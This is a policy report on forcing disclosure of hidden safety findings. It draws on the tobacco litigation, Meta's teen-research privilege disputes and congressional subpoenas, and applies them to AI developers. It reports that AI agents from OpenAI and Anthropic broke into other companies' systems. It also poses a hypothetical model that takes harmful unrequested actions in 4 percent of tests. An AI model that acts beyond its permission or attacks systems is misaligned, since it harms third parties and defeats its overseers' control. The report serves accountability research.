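Fitzpatrick instead ordered the companies to sort the documents by subject, so that Gehan could read a random sample from each category and decide about the whole category. When the companies refused to propose categories, he adopted Minnesota's list. It had twelve headings, one split into three parts, for a total of fourteen categories. These included scientific research, public statements, cigarette ingredients and design, young people, advertising, and document destruction.

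### The special master's two reports

Gehan began with the roughly 2,000 disputed Liggett papers. At a three-day hearing in July 1997, the companies could call any witnesses and present evidence without Minnesota's lawyers in the room. They called one witness, who discussed two documents. In September Gehan recommended releasing 834 documents. He found that the companies had failed to rebut the evidence of fraud, except on ordinary research grants that the council's scientific board had approved. Fitzpatrick adopted the recommendation in December, with minor changes, and asked whether the companies had claimed privilege so widely to build a bigger "haystack."

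Gehan then turned to the other companies' papers. He told the companies in advance which documents he had picked at random, and they promptly withdrew their claims for many of them. He kept those documents in the sample because removing them would have made the remaining claims look stronger than they were. The withdrawals suggest that the companies had not believed many of their own claims.

His 144-page report of February 10, 1998, came out after the trial had begun. It recommended opening four of the fourteen categories, about 39,000 documents in all:

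- papers that other courts had ordered released, together with some that Minnesota's lawyers had picked from the logs;
- scientific research on smoking and health;
- the special projects;
- public statements about smoking and health.

Fitzpatrick adopted the report on March 7. *A Survey Of Recent Developments In The Law* (Young, 1999) quotes his view that abuse of privilege over "even one document taints the category." He therefore released the papers partly because of what they were and partly as a punishment. The companies asked two state courts and then the US Supreme Court to stop him. The Supreme Court refused on April 6, and the companies handed over the documents soon after.

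### What the released papers contained

One of them was a 1955 report by Alan Rodgman, a scientist at Reynolds. In its log, the company had described the report as confidential information to help lawyers give advice "concerning a smoking and health issue," but its title was "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies." It summarized existing studies, including one in which people who smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day were about 50 times as likely to develop lung cancer as nonsmokers. Ciresi and colleagues believe that publishing such reports in the 1950s would have had dramatic consequences. Scientists would have learned little from a summary of existing studies, but a jury could have seen from it what Reynolds knew.

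A memorandum by Reynolds's outside lawyers recorded how the company had handled awkward findings. Claude Teague, a scientist, told them that the legal department had advised against circulating his 1953 survey of cancer research. He believed that the general counsel had also wanted all copies collected and destroyed. Around 1965 to 1967, another scientist was identifying cancer-causing chemicals called nitrosamines in smoke. He was told to keep his results in his laboratory notebooks and not write a final report.

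Ciresi and colleagues overstate one document about the closing of Victor DeNoble's nicotine laboratory at Philip Morris, a summary by Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that worked for the industry. According to the summary, it "could be easily concluded" that the law firm's unfavorable analysis of DeNoble's work had led to his dismissal. But the summary dates the dismissal to the spring, and the firm sent that analysis in July 1984, so the analysis cannot have led to the dismissal, although earlier advice may well have.

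### The settlement and the depositories

The case settled on May 8, 1998, just before going to the jury, so the jury never decided whether the companies had committed fraud. They agreed to pay Minnesota an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million over five. The settlement also barred them from making material misrepresentations.

The 39,000 documents probably added to the pressure to settle, but they arrived only a month before the trial ended. For most of the trial, Minnesota relied on documents from the ordinary production. When Philip Morris's chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, testified in March, he said of deaths from smoking, "I don't know if anybody has died." Minnesota could compare answers like that with the British scientists' 1958 report on what people in the American industry privately believed.

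Under the settlement, the public could read the ordinary documents in two depositories, one in Minneapolis for the American companies and one in Guildford, England, for the British American Tobacco group. The Minneapolis depository also had searchable lists of the documents the companies had produced. Other states suing the industry got the set that Minnesota's lawyers had copied, which saved them from reading 35 million pages. In 1999 the formerly privileged papers were still unavailable in Minneapolis, and people read them on a congressional website.

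### What stayed withheld

The release left out about 191,000 documents, or 83 percent of those for which the companies had claimed privilege. Gehan left ten categories closed, including those on young people, advertising, cigarette design and document destruction, but he concluded that Minnesota should be able to inspect papers on nicotine addiction and manipulation, even privileged ones. Many of the other withheld documents may have contained ordinary legal advice. Fitzpatrick thought a less cautious special master might have released more. The settlement ended Minnesota's own effort to get the withheld documents.

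Other papers may no longer have existed. At a 1986 meeting, British American Tobacco's lawyers discussed a "spring clean" of loose papers at its research center before reviewing its files for possible lawsuits. According to the record of the meeting, this could include destroying earlier drafts. A Reynolds document contained a promise to remove certain reports from the research files if the company's defense in lawsuits required it. These papers prove that the companies considered destroying evidence, but not how much they destroyed.

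### The objection to judging unread documents

McDermott argues that Gehan's method removed privilege from documents that no judge had read. A random sample can show roughly how many documents in a category are wrongly marked as privileged without identifying which of the unread ones are. McDermott says the sample was under half of one percent of the documents, and Philip Morris had about three hours to defend 175 documents, or roughly a minute each. He puts the whole sample at 834 documents, which is also the number of Liggett papers released, so he may have confused the two.

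The weakest part of the procedure was that any of the ten companies in the case could lose valid privilege claims because another had abused the same category. According to McDermott, Fitzpatrick even released certain documents that he acknowledged were privileged. Gehan could have reduced the problem by judging each company's documents separately within a category.

McDermott prefers the approach of a later federal case against the industry, in which the judge allowed each side 500 challenges a month. At that rate, challenging all 230,000 documents would have taken more than 38 years. Minnesota would have had to pick out the important ones using log entries that contained almost no information. The companies had written those entries, so they were largely to blame for the shortcut.

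Courts that read smaller sets of documents one by one upheld some privilege claims and rejected many. In Florida, a special master considered 13 documents and released eight under the crime-fraud exception. Young describes a Kansas case in which the judge found that 24 of 33 documents had never been privileged and that only two fell under the exception. In Washington State, the judge ordered most of the documents released in full but let the companies black out parts of six. These results support Minnesota's claim that the industry had abused privilege, but they also make it likely that some of the 39,000 papers deserved protection.

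The appeals courts did not settle whether the method was fair. The Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled that the companies had challenged the categories too late. The state's supreme court called a line-by-line review "an impossibility," but said it was not deciding whether Fitzpatrick's procedure was proper. A later court could therefore copy the procedure, but the Minnesota rulings do not require it to.

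Imwinkelried and McCall agree that the tobacco research had to be disclosed, but they worry about the effect on other companies. Safety research almost always has a business purpose, so under Gehan's reasoning it would almost never be privileged. A company that expects to hand over every bad result may decide not to look for any. They suggest a separate privilege for a company's critical studies of its own products. A company would lose the privilege if it published a misleading selection of the results, as the cigarette makers had done.

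The tobacco papers give some support to this worry. William Dunn, a scientist at Philip Morris, wrote in 1980 that the industry's lawyers had for years opposed all biological research so that the companies could claim not to know of any link between smoking and disease. The privilege that Imwinkelried and McCall propose might have weakened that motive. Gehan's answer was to count a failure to do appropriate safety research as part of the fraudulent conduct, so that ignorance would be risky too.

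## What lawsuits can extract from AI developers

Minnesota could sue the cigarette makers because it had paid to treat sick smokers. Someone who suspects an AI developer of hiding a dangerous test result may have no such loss, and even someone who does would have to meet other legal requirements.

### From complaint to public document

A lawsuit makes a hidden finding public only if the plaintiff gets through all of these stages:

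1. The plaintiff needs standing. In federal court this means a concrete injury that the developer caused and that a court can remedy.
2. The claim has to make the finding relevant. A suit over a suicide can reach tests of how a model answers suicidal users, but probably not tests of whether it can write malware.
3. The complaint has to survive a motion to dismiss, in which the developer argues that the plaintiff would lose even if every alleged fact were true. Judges often hold back most discovery until they have ruled on it.
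4. The plaintiff has to defeat any claim of privilege.
5. Someone has to get the document out from under the protective order, usually by using it in a court filing or at trial and opposing a request to seal it.

Standing is usually the hardest of these if the feared harm has not happened. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court held that the 6,332 whose reports the bureau had not sent to anyone could not claim damages for the error. Customers of a risky model that has not yet hurt them are in a similar position. They could claim they overpaid for a product advertised as safe, but that loss might be a few months' subscription fees.

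Surviving a motion to dismiss is almost as hard. A federal complaint must allege facts that make the claim plausible, and the plaintiff may need the hidden document to know them. Leaks and the company's own disclosures can supply those facts.

Consumer protection laws generally let state attorneys general sue over deceptive statements without first proving that the deception injured anyone.

### Suits over deaths

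Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, so they could describe what the chatbot had told him about suicide without waiting for legal discovery.

Other families have since sued. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's suit that blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that brings such cases, announced more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the group and other lawyers had already filed a dozen complaints, and California's courts have combined many of them in one proceeding. That makes it easier for the plaintiffs' lawyers to share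 what they find, which protective orders often prevented in the tobacco cases.

Plaintiffs have standing when someone has died, so OpenAI has used other defenses. One suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the company could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn. If that argument doesn't get the suit dismissed, it could hurt OpenAI in discovery, because the company's internal warnings are relevant to what it could have known.

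The users or their families already had the conversations, so any hidden findings would be the company's tests of how its models treat people in distress and its reasons for releasing the models anyway.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. In September it asked for a temporary injunction that would stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Florida's attorney general said that OpenAI was unable to regulate its own technology properly (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The court does not appear to have granted the request. Even a failed request can bring evidence out early, because the judge may allow limited discovery before ruling.

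Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims while its products were harmful. Most of the harms they list involve conversations with ChatGPT, such as encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. But the complaints also cover agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which is the claim in these suits closest to the kind of finding that would worry an AI safety researcher.

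The complaints rely on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. Without those, the states could have alleged much less about agents. The suits are too new to have produced internal documents.

Courts in nine states will now consider many of the same claims in parallel, so OpenAI could keep a damaging paper secret only if all of them kept it sealed. If each court independently had a one-in-five chance of releasing the paper, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87 percent. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because judges read each other's rulings, though they do not always follow them.

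### Musk's suit and the copyright cases

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and the case went to a three-week trial in spring 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

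The case revealed little about OpenAI's models, though it revealed a lot about the company's founders. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) describes Sam Altman's testimony that Musk had once wanted a 90 percent stake and proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. Musk did accuse the company of failing to put safety first, according to CTV News' *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*, and his lawyer reminded jurors that several witnesses had questioned Altman's honesty. OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever had testified before the trial about a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying. These accusations are a reason to check Altman's statements about safety, but they are not safety findings. Musk's claims were about money and a charitable mission, so internal test results had little bearing on them.

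The copyright suits also concern something other than safety, but they have tested OpenAI's claims of privilege. Authors suing the company wanted to know why it had deleted datasets made from pirated books. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) recounts that OpenAI first attributed the deletion to "non-use" and then claimed privilege when the authors asked about that reason. The authors argued that OpenAI had waived the privilege by giving the reason, and that the crime-fraud exception applied. The court granted their motion in part. The authors had already obtained some internal Slack messages and emails about the deletion, according to a Bloomberg Law article excerpted in Currier's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* (2025). A developer that deleted unwelcome test data and explained the deletion in court could face the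 same argument.

Meta fared better on this point in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another suit by authors over AI training. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) gave Meta three days to hand over withheld papers for the judge to read in private. But in its later *Discovery Order*, the court refused to apply the crime-fraud exception to a document Meta created after the alleged crime.

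### Shareholders and subscribers

No shareholder suit appears to have forced an AI developer to disclose a hidden test result. Once a company's shares trade publicly, investors can sue if it misled them about a danger and the share price fell when the truth came out. In most such cases, federal law pauses discovery until the judge rules on the motion to dismiss, so investors usually have to learn about the danger some other way first. Shareholders of a Delaware company, even a private one, can also ask to inspect certain records if they have credible grounds to suspect wrongdoing. That right mainly covers board papers, and the company can usually require shareholders to keep them confidential.

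A more unusual suit might force developers to disclose more. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 four paying subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown in AI development. A developer could defend itself by showing that it slowed down on its own because of what it had found in its models, but it would then have to produce the evidence. It could not simply argue that the slowdown made everyone safer, because in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding on safety grounds.

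### Meta's research on teenagers

The closest modern match to the tobacco litigation is the set of lawsuits over Instagram and Facebook. Meta, like the cigarette makers, had studied what its products did to customers. Families began suing social media companies in large numbers in 2022, and that October a panel of federal judges combined the cases and sent them to a court in Oakland. School districts began suing in January 2023. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta in federal court, and the District of Columbia sued it in its own Superior Court.

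In November 2025, the school districts' lawyers put some of this research before the court in a brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (Lieff Cabraser, 2025). In one Meta study, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2025), people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week reported less anxiety, depression and loneliness. Meta halted the study and did not publish the result. An employee asked whether a leak would make Meta look like tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves." Meta has said that it stopped the work because the method was flawed. That may be right, since people who give up an app may report feeling better because they expect to. Meta's answer would have been stronger if it had published the study along with its flaws.

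The dispute over Meta's lawyers concerned four documents written between November 2022 and July 2023, when the first lawsuits were already under way. They are messages among Meta's researchers. D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued on October 23, 2025, describes them:

- In two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government investigators could use them.
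- One was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health.
- One was about legal advice on a presentation for executives, which covered teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

Meta had handed all four to the District, then took them back, claiming they were privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that the crime-fraud exception applied. In the District, that exception also covers other misconduct that undermines the court process. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability, but she did not decide whether it had done so.

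The District also argued that Meta waived the privilege when an executive publicly denied in 2021 that the company buried research it disliked. Williams rejected this argument because the executive had not disclosed any legal advice or spoken to gain an advantage in the lawsuit. An AI developer can therefore publicly claim to be open about safety without automatically waiving the privilege.

### Three courts and the same four documents

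Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget, *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). The company asked Williams to reconsider. She refused in January 2026 and accused it of "sleight of hand," according to Curley (2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*).

Within two weeks, two California courts had reviewed the same documents and upheld the privilege. The federal magistrate judge accepted that advice to destroy evidence would not be privileged, but he found that nobody had destroyed anything, because Meta still had the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains that the judge ordered Meta to produce those versions, some of which it had never handed over. *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta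 privilege claims in social media MDL* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that in May the same judge again upheld the privilege and ordered Meta to produce the original of the disputed slide deck.

The federal result may be better than it sounds for someone looking for a hidden finding. The researchers' messages show why Meta changed its papers, which helps to prove bad intent, but the earlier drafts contain what Meta took out. A reader could find the missing statistics by comparing the versions, without reading any legal advice.

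The Los Angeles court went further in Meta's favor, holding that lawyers may advise in confidence on the direction of future research, how to describe the findings and whether to publish them, so long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. Under that rule, a developer's lawyers could privately recommend not running a test that might go badly. The opposing side could point out that the test was not run but could not see the advice.

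The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta's appeal in the District, argues for this approach. Lawyers routinely check drafts for careless wording, such as an employee's guess written up as the company's conclusion, and almost any such advice could make a later lawsuit harder to win. The business groups are right that "obfuscate" is too vague a test. But their argument is stronger when a lawyer fixes a badly worded sentence than when a lawyer wants accurate numbers removed from a presentation to company leaders.

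On July 16, 2026, the District's appeals court refused to overturn Williams's order. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court as saying that Meta could win at that stage only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" a finding of fraud. The court thus did not endorse all her reasoning. Meta had to hand the four documents to the District, but that did not by itself make them public.

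### The trial and the settlement

Four states took Meta to trial in Oakland before Judge Gonzalez Rogers on August 18, 2026. Three days later she said that, in her view, a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which privilege does not protect. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she added that even if a lawyer's instruction to change a report is privileged, the researcher can testify about what the original contained. A developer that sends its safety tests through its legal department would have trouble under that approach. But she was ruling mid-trial on one witness, former researcher Jason Sattizahn, and said she would decide on each communication separately. She also doubted that his work was relevant, because he had studied virtual reality and the case was about social media. A developer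 could similarly object that a bad result came from a different model.

On August 25 the jury saw a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that lawyers were removing teen safety information from papers for executives. MLex (2026) reports that the missing statistics showed Instagram sending material about suicide, eating disorders and violence to teenagers at a much higher rate than to adults. This description closely matches the fourth disputed document.

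Meta settled the next day with 52 attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the price at up to $17.1 billion, of which about $5 billion depends on whether Meta's competitors accept similar terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The deal also ended the District's suit, according to a statement by its attorney general reposted in *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* (Congress Heights on the Rise, 2026). It did not end the suits by families and school districts. The parties must have started negotiating such a large settlement before the jury saw the chat, so the chat can't have been the only reason they settled.

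### How long it took

| Case | Filed | What came out, and when | Time from filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota against the tobacco companies | August 1994 | Formerly privileged papers, April 1998 | 3 years 8 months |
| Families and school districts against Meta and others | From 2022; combined in October 2022 | Brief describing Meta's internal studies, November 2025 | 3 years 1 month after the cases were combined |
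| 33 states against Meta | October 2023 | Unsealed parts of the complaint, November 2023 | About 5 weeks |
| District of Columbia against Meta | October 2023 | Appeals court lets the order on four documents stand, July 2026 | 2 years 9 months |
| States' trial against Meta | October 2023 | Jury sees the chat about lawyers' edits, August 2026 | 2 years 10 months |
| Musk against OpenAI | 2024 | Papers and testimony at trial, spring 2026 | About 2 years |

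The five weeks are misleading because the states had been investigating Meta since 2021 and, when they sued, already had the details described in Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023). The fairest comparison with Minnesota is the District's case, which also depended on privileged papers. It was about 11 months faster, but it involved four documents, compared with 39,000 in Minnesota.

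Most of the other material came out when lawyers used it in filings. Documents that stay in the lawyers' files normally remain secret. The *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the social media litigation explains that a company needs "compelling reasons" to keep a document sealed once it is part of the argument over whether a case should go to trial. Tech Oversight Project (2026) lists Meta exhibits that became partly public in January, seven months before the states' trial.

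### Arbitration, sealed settlements and deleted messages

A company's terms of use can require customers to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. OpenAI's terms require this of most American consumers unless they opt out in time. Arbitrators allow less discovery than judges do. But the clause has not stopped the suits over deaths, partly because a minor can often cancel a contract and a bereaved parent may never have agreed to one. It also does not bind a state attorney general or a non-customer whose computers an AI agent attacks.

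A settlement can end a case before the documents become public. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' suits, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy, without publishing the terms. Meta's settlement with the states gives an independent auditor access to the company's data and internal communications. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The terms Bansal and Hendrix describe don't include a public archive like Minnesota's.

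Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act limits this kind of secrecy. It forbids courts from concealing a "public hazard" and makes private agreements to conceal one unenforceable. The Act defines a hazard as something that "has caused and is likely to cause injury," so it would apply to a chatbot that had already harmed someone, but not to a model whose only harmful actions took place in tests.

Deletion is a greater danger when nobody has been hurt, because a company's duty to preserve evidence begins only when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Before that, it may usually delete chats and old files on a routine schedule, unless another law requires it to keep them. After that, a court can penalize it for deleting evidence. In 2023 the judge in Epic Games' antitrust suit against Google told jurors they could assume that chats Google had failed to save would have hurt its case. In May 2025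 a judge in the copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The federal rule on lost electronic evidence, which Berman quotes, allows penalties only if the company should have preserved the material and no other source can replace it. If staff discussed a test result only in disappearing messages, long before anyone thought of suing, no record might survive and a court might have no grounds to penalize the company.

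### Proposals to change developers' liability

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let users and attorneys general sue over defects and missing warnings. Neither bill appears to have become law, but either could help more plaintiffs survive a motion to dismiss.

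Expanding developers' liability does not always give plaintiffs more access to internal documents. If plaintiffs could win damages for any harm from a defective model without proving what the developer knew, a judge might see less reason to let them search the company's files for evidence of that knowledge. Internal findings matter much more when plaintiffs claim that the company failed to warn people or deceived them.

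Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers publish certain technical documents about the models. This could keep some findings hidden, because fewer injured people could sue. But it could also help expose findings, because a developer found to have omitted required information could lose its protection, which would give plaintiffs a good reason to look for omissions.

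### The invented example in court

The developer in the invented example knows that its model took harmful actions in 40 of 1,000 trials, and it has marked the report as privileged. A customer whose files the model damaged would have standing, but would probably end up in arbitration even after tracing the damage to the model. A business whose systems the model attacked would be a better plaintiff because it would have its own server logs and no arbitration agreement. The developer might still pay it to settle quietly.

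A state attorney general could sue even if nobody had been hurt, as long as the developer had told customers something false, such as that the model never acts without permission. The complaint would still need some fact to make the accusation plausible. An employee's tip or an incident at another company might be enough.

If the case survived, the state could ask for every test of unrequested actions. The developer would probably have to hand over the logs. Under any of the three courts' approaches to Meta's papers, it would have trouble withholding the 4 percent figure by claiming legal privilege, though it might still protect the lawyers' comments on the report. It would then argue that the logs contained trade secrets or would help attackers misuse the model. A judge could accept that and seal the logs but release the figure, which is what the public most needs.

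If a suit were filed in January 2027 and moved as fast as the states' case against Meta, a jury would see the hidden safety finding in November 2029. If the developer settled a month earlier, the public would learn only what had already appeared in unsealed filings.

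## What legislatures and regulators can compel

A lawsuit might take nearly three years to put a hidden finding before a jury, but a congressional committee can demand the documents within weeks. The committee doesn't need an injured plaintiff or proof of wrongdoing, and it can publish what it receives. Two House chairmen used these powers on cigarette makers in the 1990s. Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, was a longtime critic of the industry, and Thomas Bliley, a Virginia Republican, was one of its closest allies.

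### Waxman's hearings

On April 14, 1994, Waxman's subcommittee on health put the heads of seven tobacco companies under oath. Ron Wyden asked each of them whether nicotine was addictive, and each said he believed it was not. The subcommittee had few internal company papers to challenge them with that day. Two weeks later, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele told the subcommittee about their rat experiments, and Merrell Williams's documents reached Waxman around the same time.

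In June, David Kessler of the Food and Drug Administration told the subcommittee that Brown & Williamson had developed a tobacco plant with about twice the usual amount of nicotine. Two days later the company's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, had to answer questions in public about the plant and the leaked papers. A newspaper could not have forced him to do that by printing the papers.

The Justice Department investigated whether the executives had lied but never charged any of them with perjury. They had testified about what they believed, and lying about a belief is very hard to prove. Republicans won the House that November. Bliley, whose Richmond district had a large Philip Morris factory nearby, took over the full committee in January 1995 and did not continue Waxman's inquiry.

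### Bliley's subpoenas

In June 1997 the companies and a group of state attorneys general agreed on a national settlement that only Congress could put into effect. It would have protected the companies from many future lawsuits. Bliley said that if the companies had committed crimes or fraud, Congress needed to know before it granted them "unprecedented immunity," Deseret News reported.

He demanded two different sets of papers, and some accounts treat them as one. The dates for 1997 come mainly from Deseret News, and those for 1998 from Reilly, in *Privilege claims for the "Bliley" documents*:

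- November 13, 1997: Bliley tells four cigarette makers to hand over 834 documents that they are withholding in Minnesota. They ignore him.
- December 4: he subpoenas the 834 documents and demands them by noon the next day.
- February 1998: his committee subpoenas the much larger second set from the Minnesota case, but waits while the companies appeal.
- April 6: the Supreme Court turns the companies down, and they give about 39,000 documents to Minnesota's lawyers. Bliley threatens them with contempt, and they give Congress its copies the same day.
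- April 22: the committee puts most of the second set online. It adds more in June.

CDC's *Committee on Commerce Tobacco Documents* states that Bliley obtained the whole online collection, more than 40,000 documents, on December 5, 1997, and published it on April 4, 1998. Neither date can be right for the larger set of 39,000. The Minnesota court's special master did not recommend releasing those documents until February 1998, and on April 4 the companies were still waiting for the Supreme Court to act. Clinton's (1998) *Statement on the House of Representatives Release of Tobacco Industry Documents* dates the release to April 22. Bliley probably obtained only the smaller set of 834 in December. The CDC's total makes sense if the website held both sets and some 400 documents that the committee added in June.

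Bliley made the papers public much sooner than the courts did. Minnesota's lawyers had received them under an order that barred public release, but the order did not bind Congress. The companies fought the release of Minnesota's own set until April 2000, two years after the committee's copies went online.

But he also depended heavily on the Minnesota case. By the time he issued his first subpoenas, the special master had read many of the 834 documents and reported evidence of fraud. The lawsuit had also separated the 39,000 from the much larger number the companies had withheld as privileged. Without the lawsuit, a committee would have had to work out what to ask for, and its staff would have had far more to read.

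### Why privilege did not stop Congress

Attorney-client privilege is a rule that judges developed for use in court. The Constitution lets each chamber of Congress make its own rules, and committees have long maintained that they may decide for themselves whether to accept a claim of privilege. Bliley told the companies' lawyer on April 6 that he would not recognize their claim. The companies repeated it in the letters that came with the documents and asked the committee to keep the documents confidential.

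The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can override attorney-client privilege. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), it said that people who receive congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep certain privileges, including this one. The remark is not binding because the case did not depend on it, but it would give an AI developer's lawyers a better argument than the cigarette makers had in 1998. The argument would matter most for legal advice, since the logs of a safety test would probably not be privileged even in court.

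A pending lawsuit is a weaker excuse for refusing to give Congress information. In *Sinclair v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a witness who had refused to answer a Senate committee because the government was already suing over the same matter. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains that Congress may demand information it needs for its own work, even if a litigant could also use it, but may not do so merely to help one side in a lawsuit. OpenAI therefore could not refuse a subpoena just because several states and families are suing it.

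### How contempt works

The Congressional Research Service describes three ways to enforce a subpoena:

1. The House or Senate can hold the person in custody until they comply. Neither has done this since the 1930s.
2. The full chamber can vote to refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution. A conviction can bring up to a year in prison, but it punishes the refusal and does not produce the papers.
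3. Congress can ask a federal court to order compliance. Someone who then disobeys is in contempt of court.

The cigarette makers gave in before any vote. They still hoped Congress would approve their settlement, and a public fight with one of their closest allies would have hurt their chances. Some AI developers likewise want Congress to replace differing state rules with one federal law. Defying a committee would make that law harder to get.

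### Whether courts could use the papers

Once the documents were online, plaintiffs in other states wanted to use them as evidence. They argued that the companies had given up privilege by handing the documents to Congress, and that documents anyone could read were no longer confidential. The companies replied that Bliley had forced them to hand the documents over.

Washington State made the plaintiffs' argument and lost. On May 5, 1998, Judge George Finkle found that the companies had taken all reasonable steps to protect their claims and that giving the papers to Bliley was "not voluntary," according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office (1998). He refused to order the companies to hand over the documents. The state's lawyers could read most of them online, where they were public, but could not count on showing them to a jury.

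Rulings in other tobacco cases were mixed. Reilly, who thinks some of them endangered basic principles, explains that courts usually find a waiver of privilege only when the disclosure was voluntary. Companies that willingly gave privileged papers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, lost the privilege. The tobacco cases are harder because the companies yielded to a threat on the day they received it. A judge could reasonably ask whether they should have held out until the House voted.

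A developer that voluntarily gives a privileged report to a committee may lose the privilege in every later lawsuit, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer a subpoena to a request.

### What Congress has asked AI developers for

As of early December 2026, no legislature appears to have subpoenaed a frontier developer's internal safety research. Members of Congress have sent many letters and received some briefings, but a company can choose how fully to answer a letter.

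The companies initiated some of the contact. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave classified briefings to a House committee's staff, and an aide called this "proactive engagement," according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Such briefings may inform lawmakers well, but attendees cannot repeat classified material in public.

The requests became more pointed after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026) reports that the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing. Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on August 10, and a similar letter went to Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue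 AI agents* (2026). The letter to OpenAI (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) asked the company to publish the logs of the Hugging Face attack and answer detailed questions by August 24. This was a request for raw evidence, but the signers belonged to the minority party and could not compel OpenAI to comply.

Casar's group also asked Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. The Next Web pointed out that a hearing required a Republican chair's agreement, while any company willing to answer a letter could do so without it.

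Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who already led a subcommittee, opened an investigation of OpenAI on September 10, complaining that it had redacted important details from its report on the attack. Axios reported that he sent 16 questions, due by October 1, and asked for a wide range of documents, including internal policies. OpenAI first responded that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Hawley does not appear to have followed up with a subpoena.

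The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) lists OpenAI and xAI among ten technology companies that had to produce, under subpoena, their communications with foreign governments about restricting speech. The companies handed over thousands of documents. Nobody with the authority of the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, has yet made a similar effort to get safety tests.

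### The New York City subpoena

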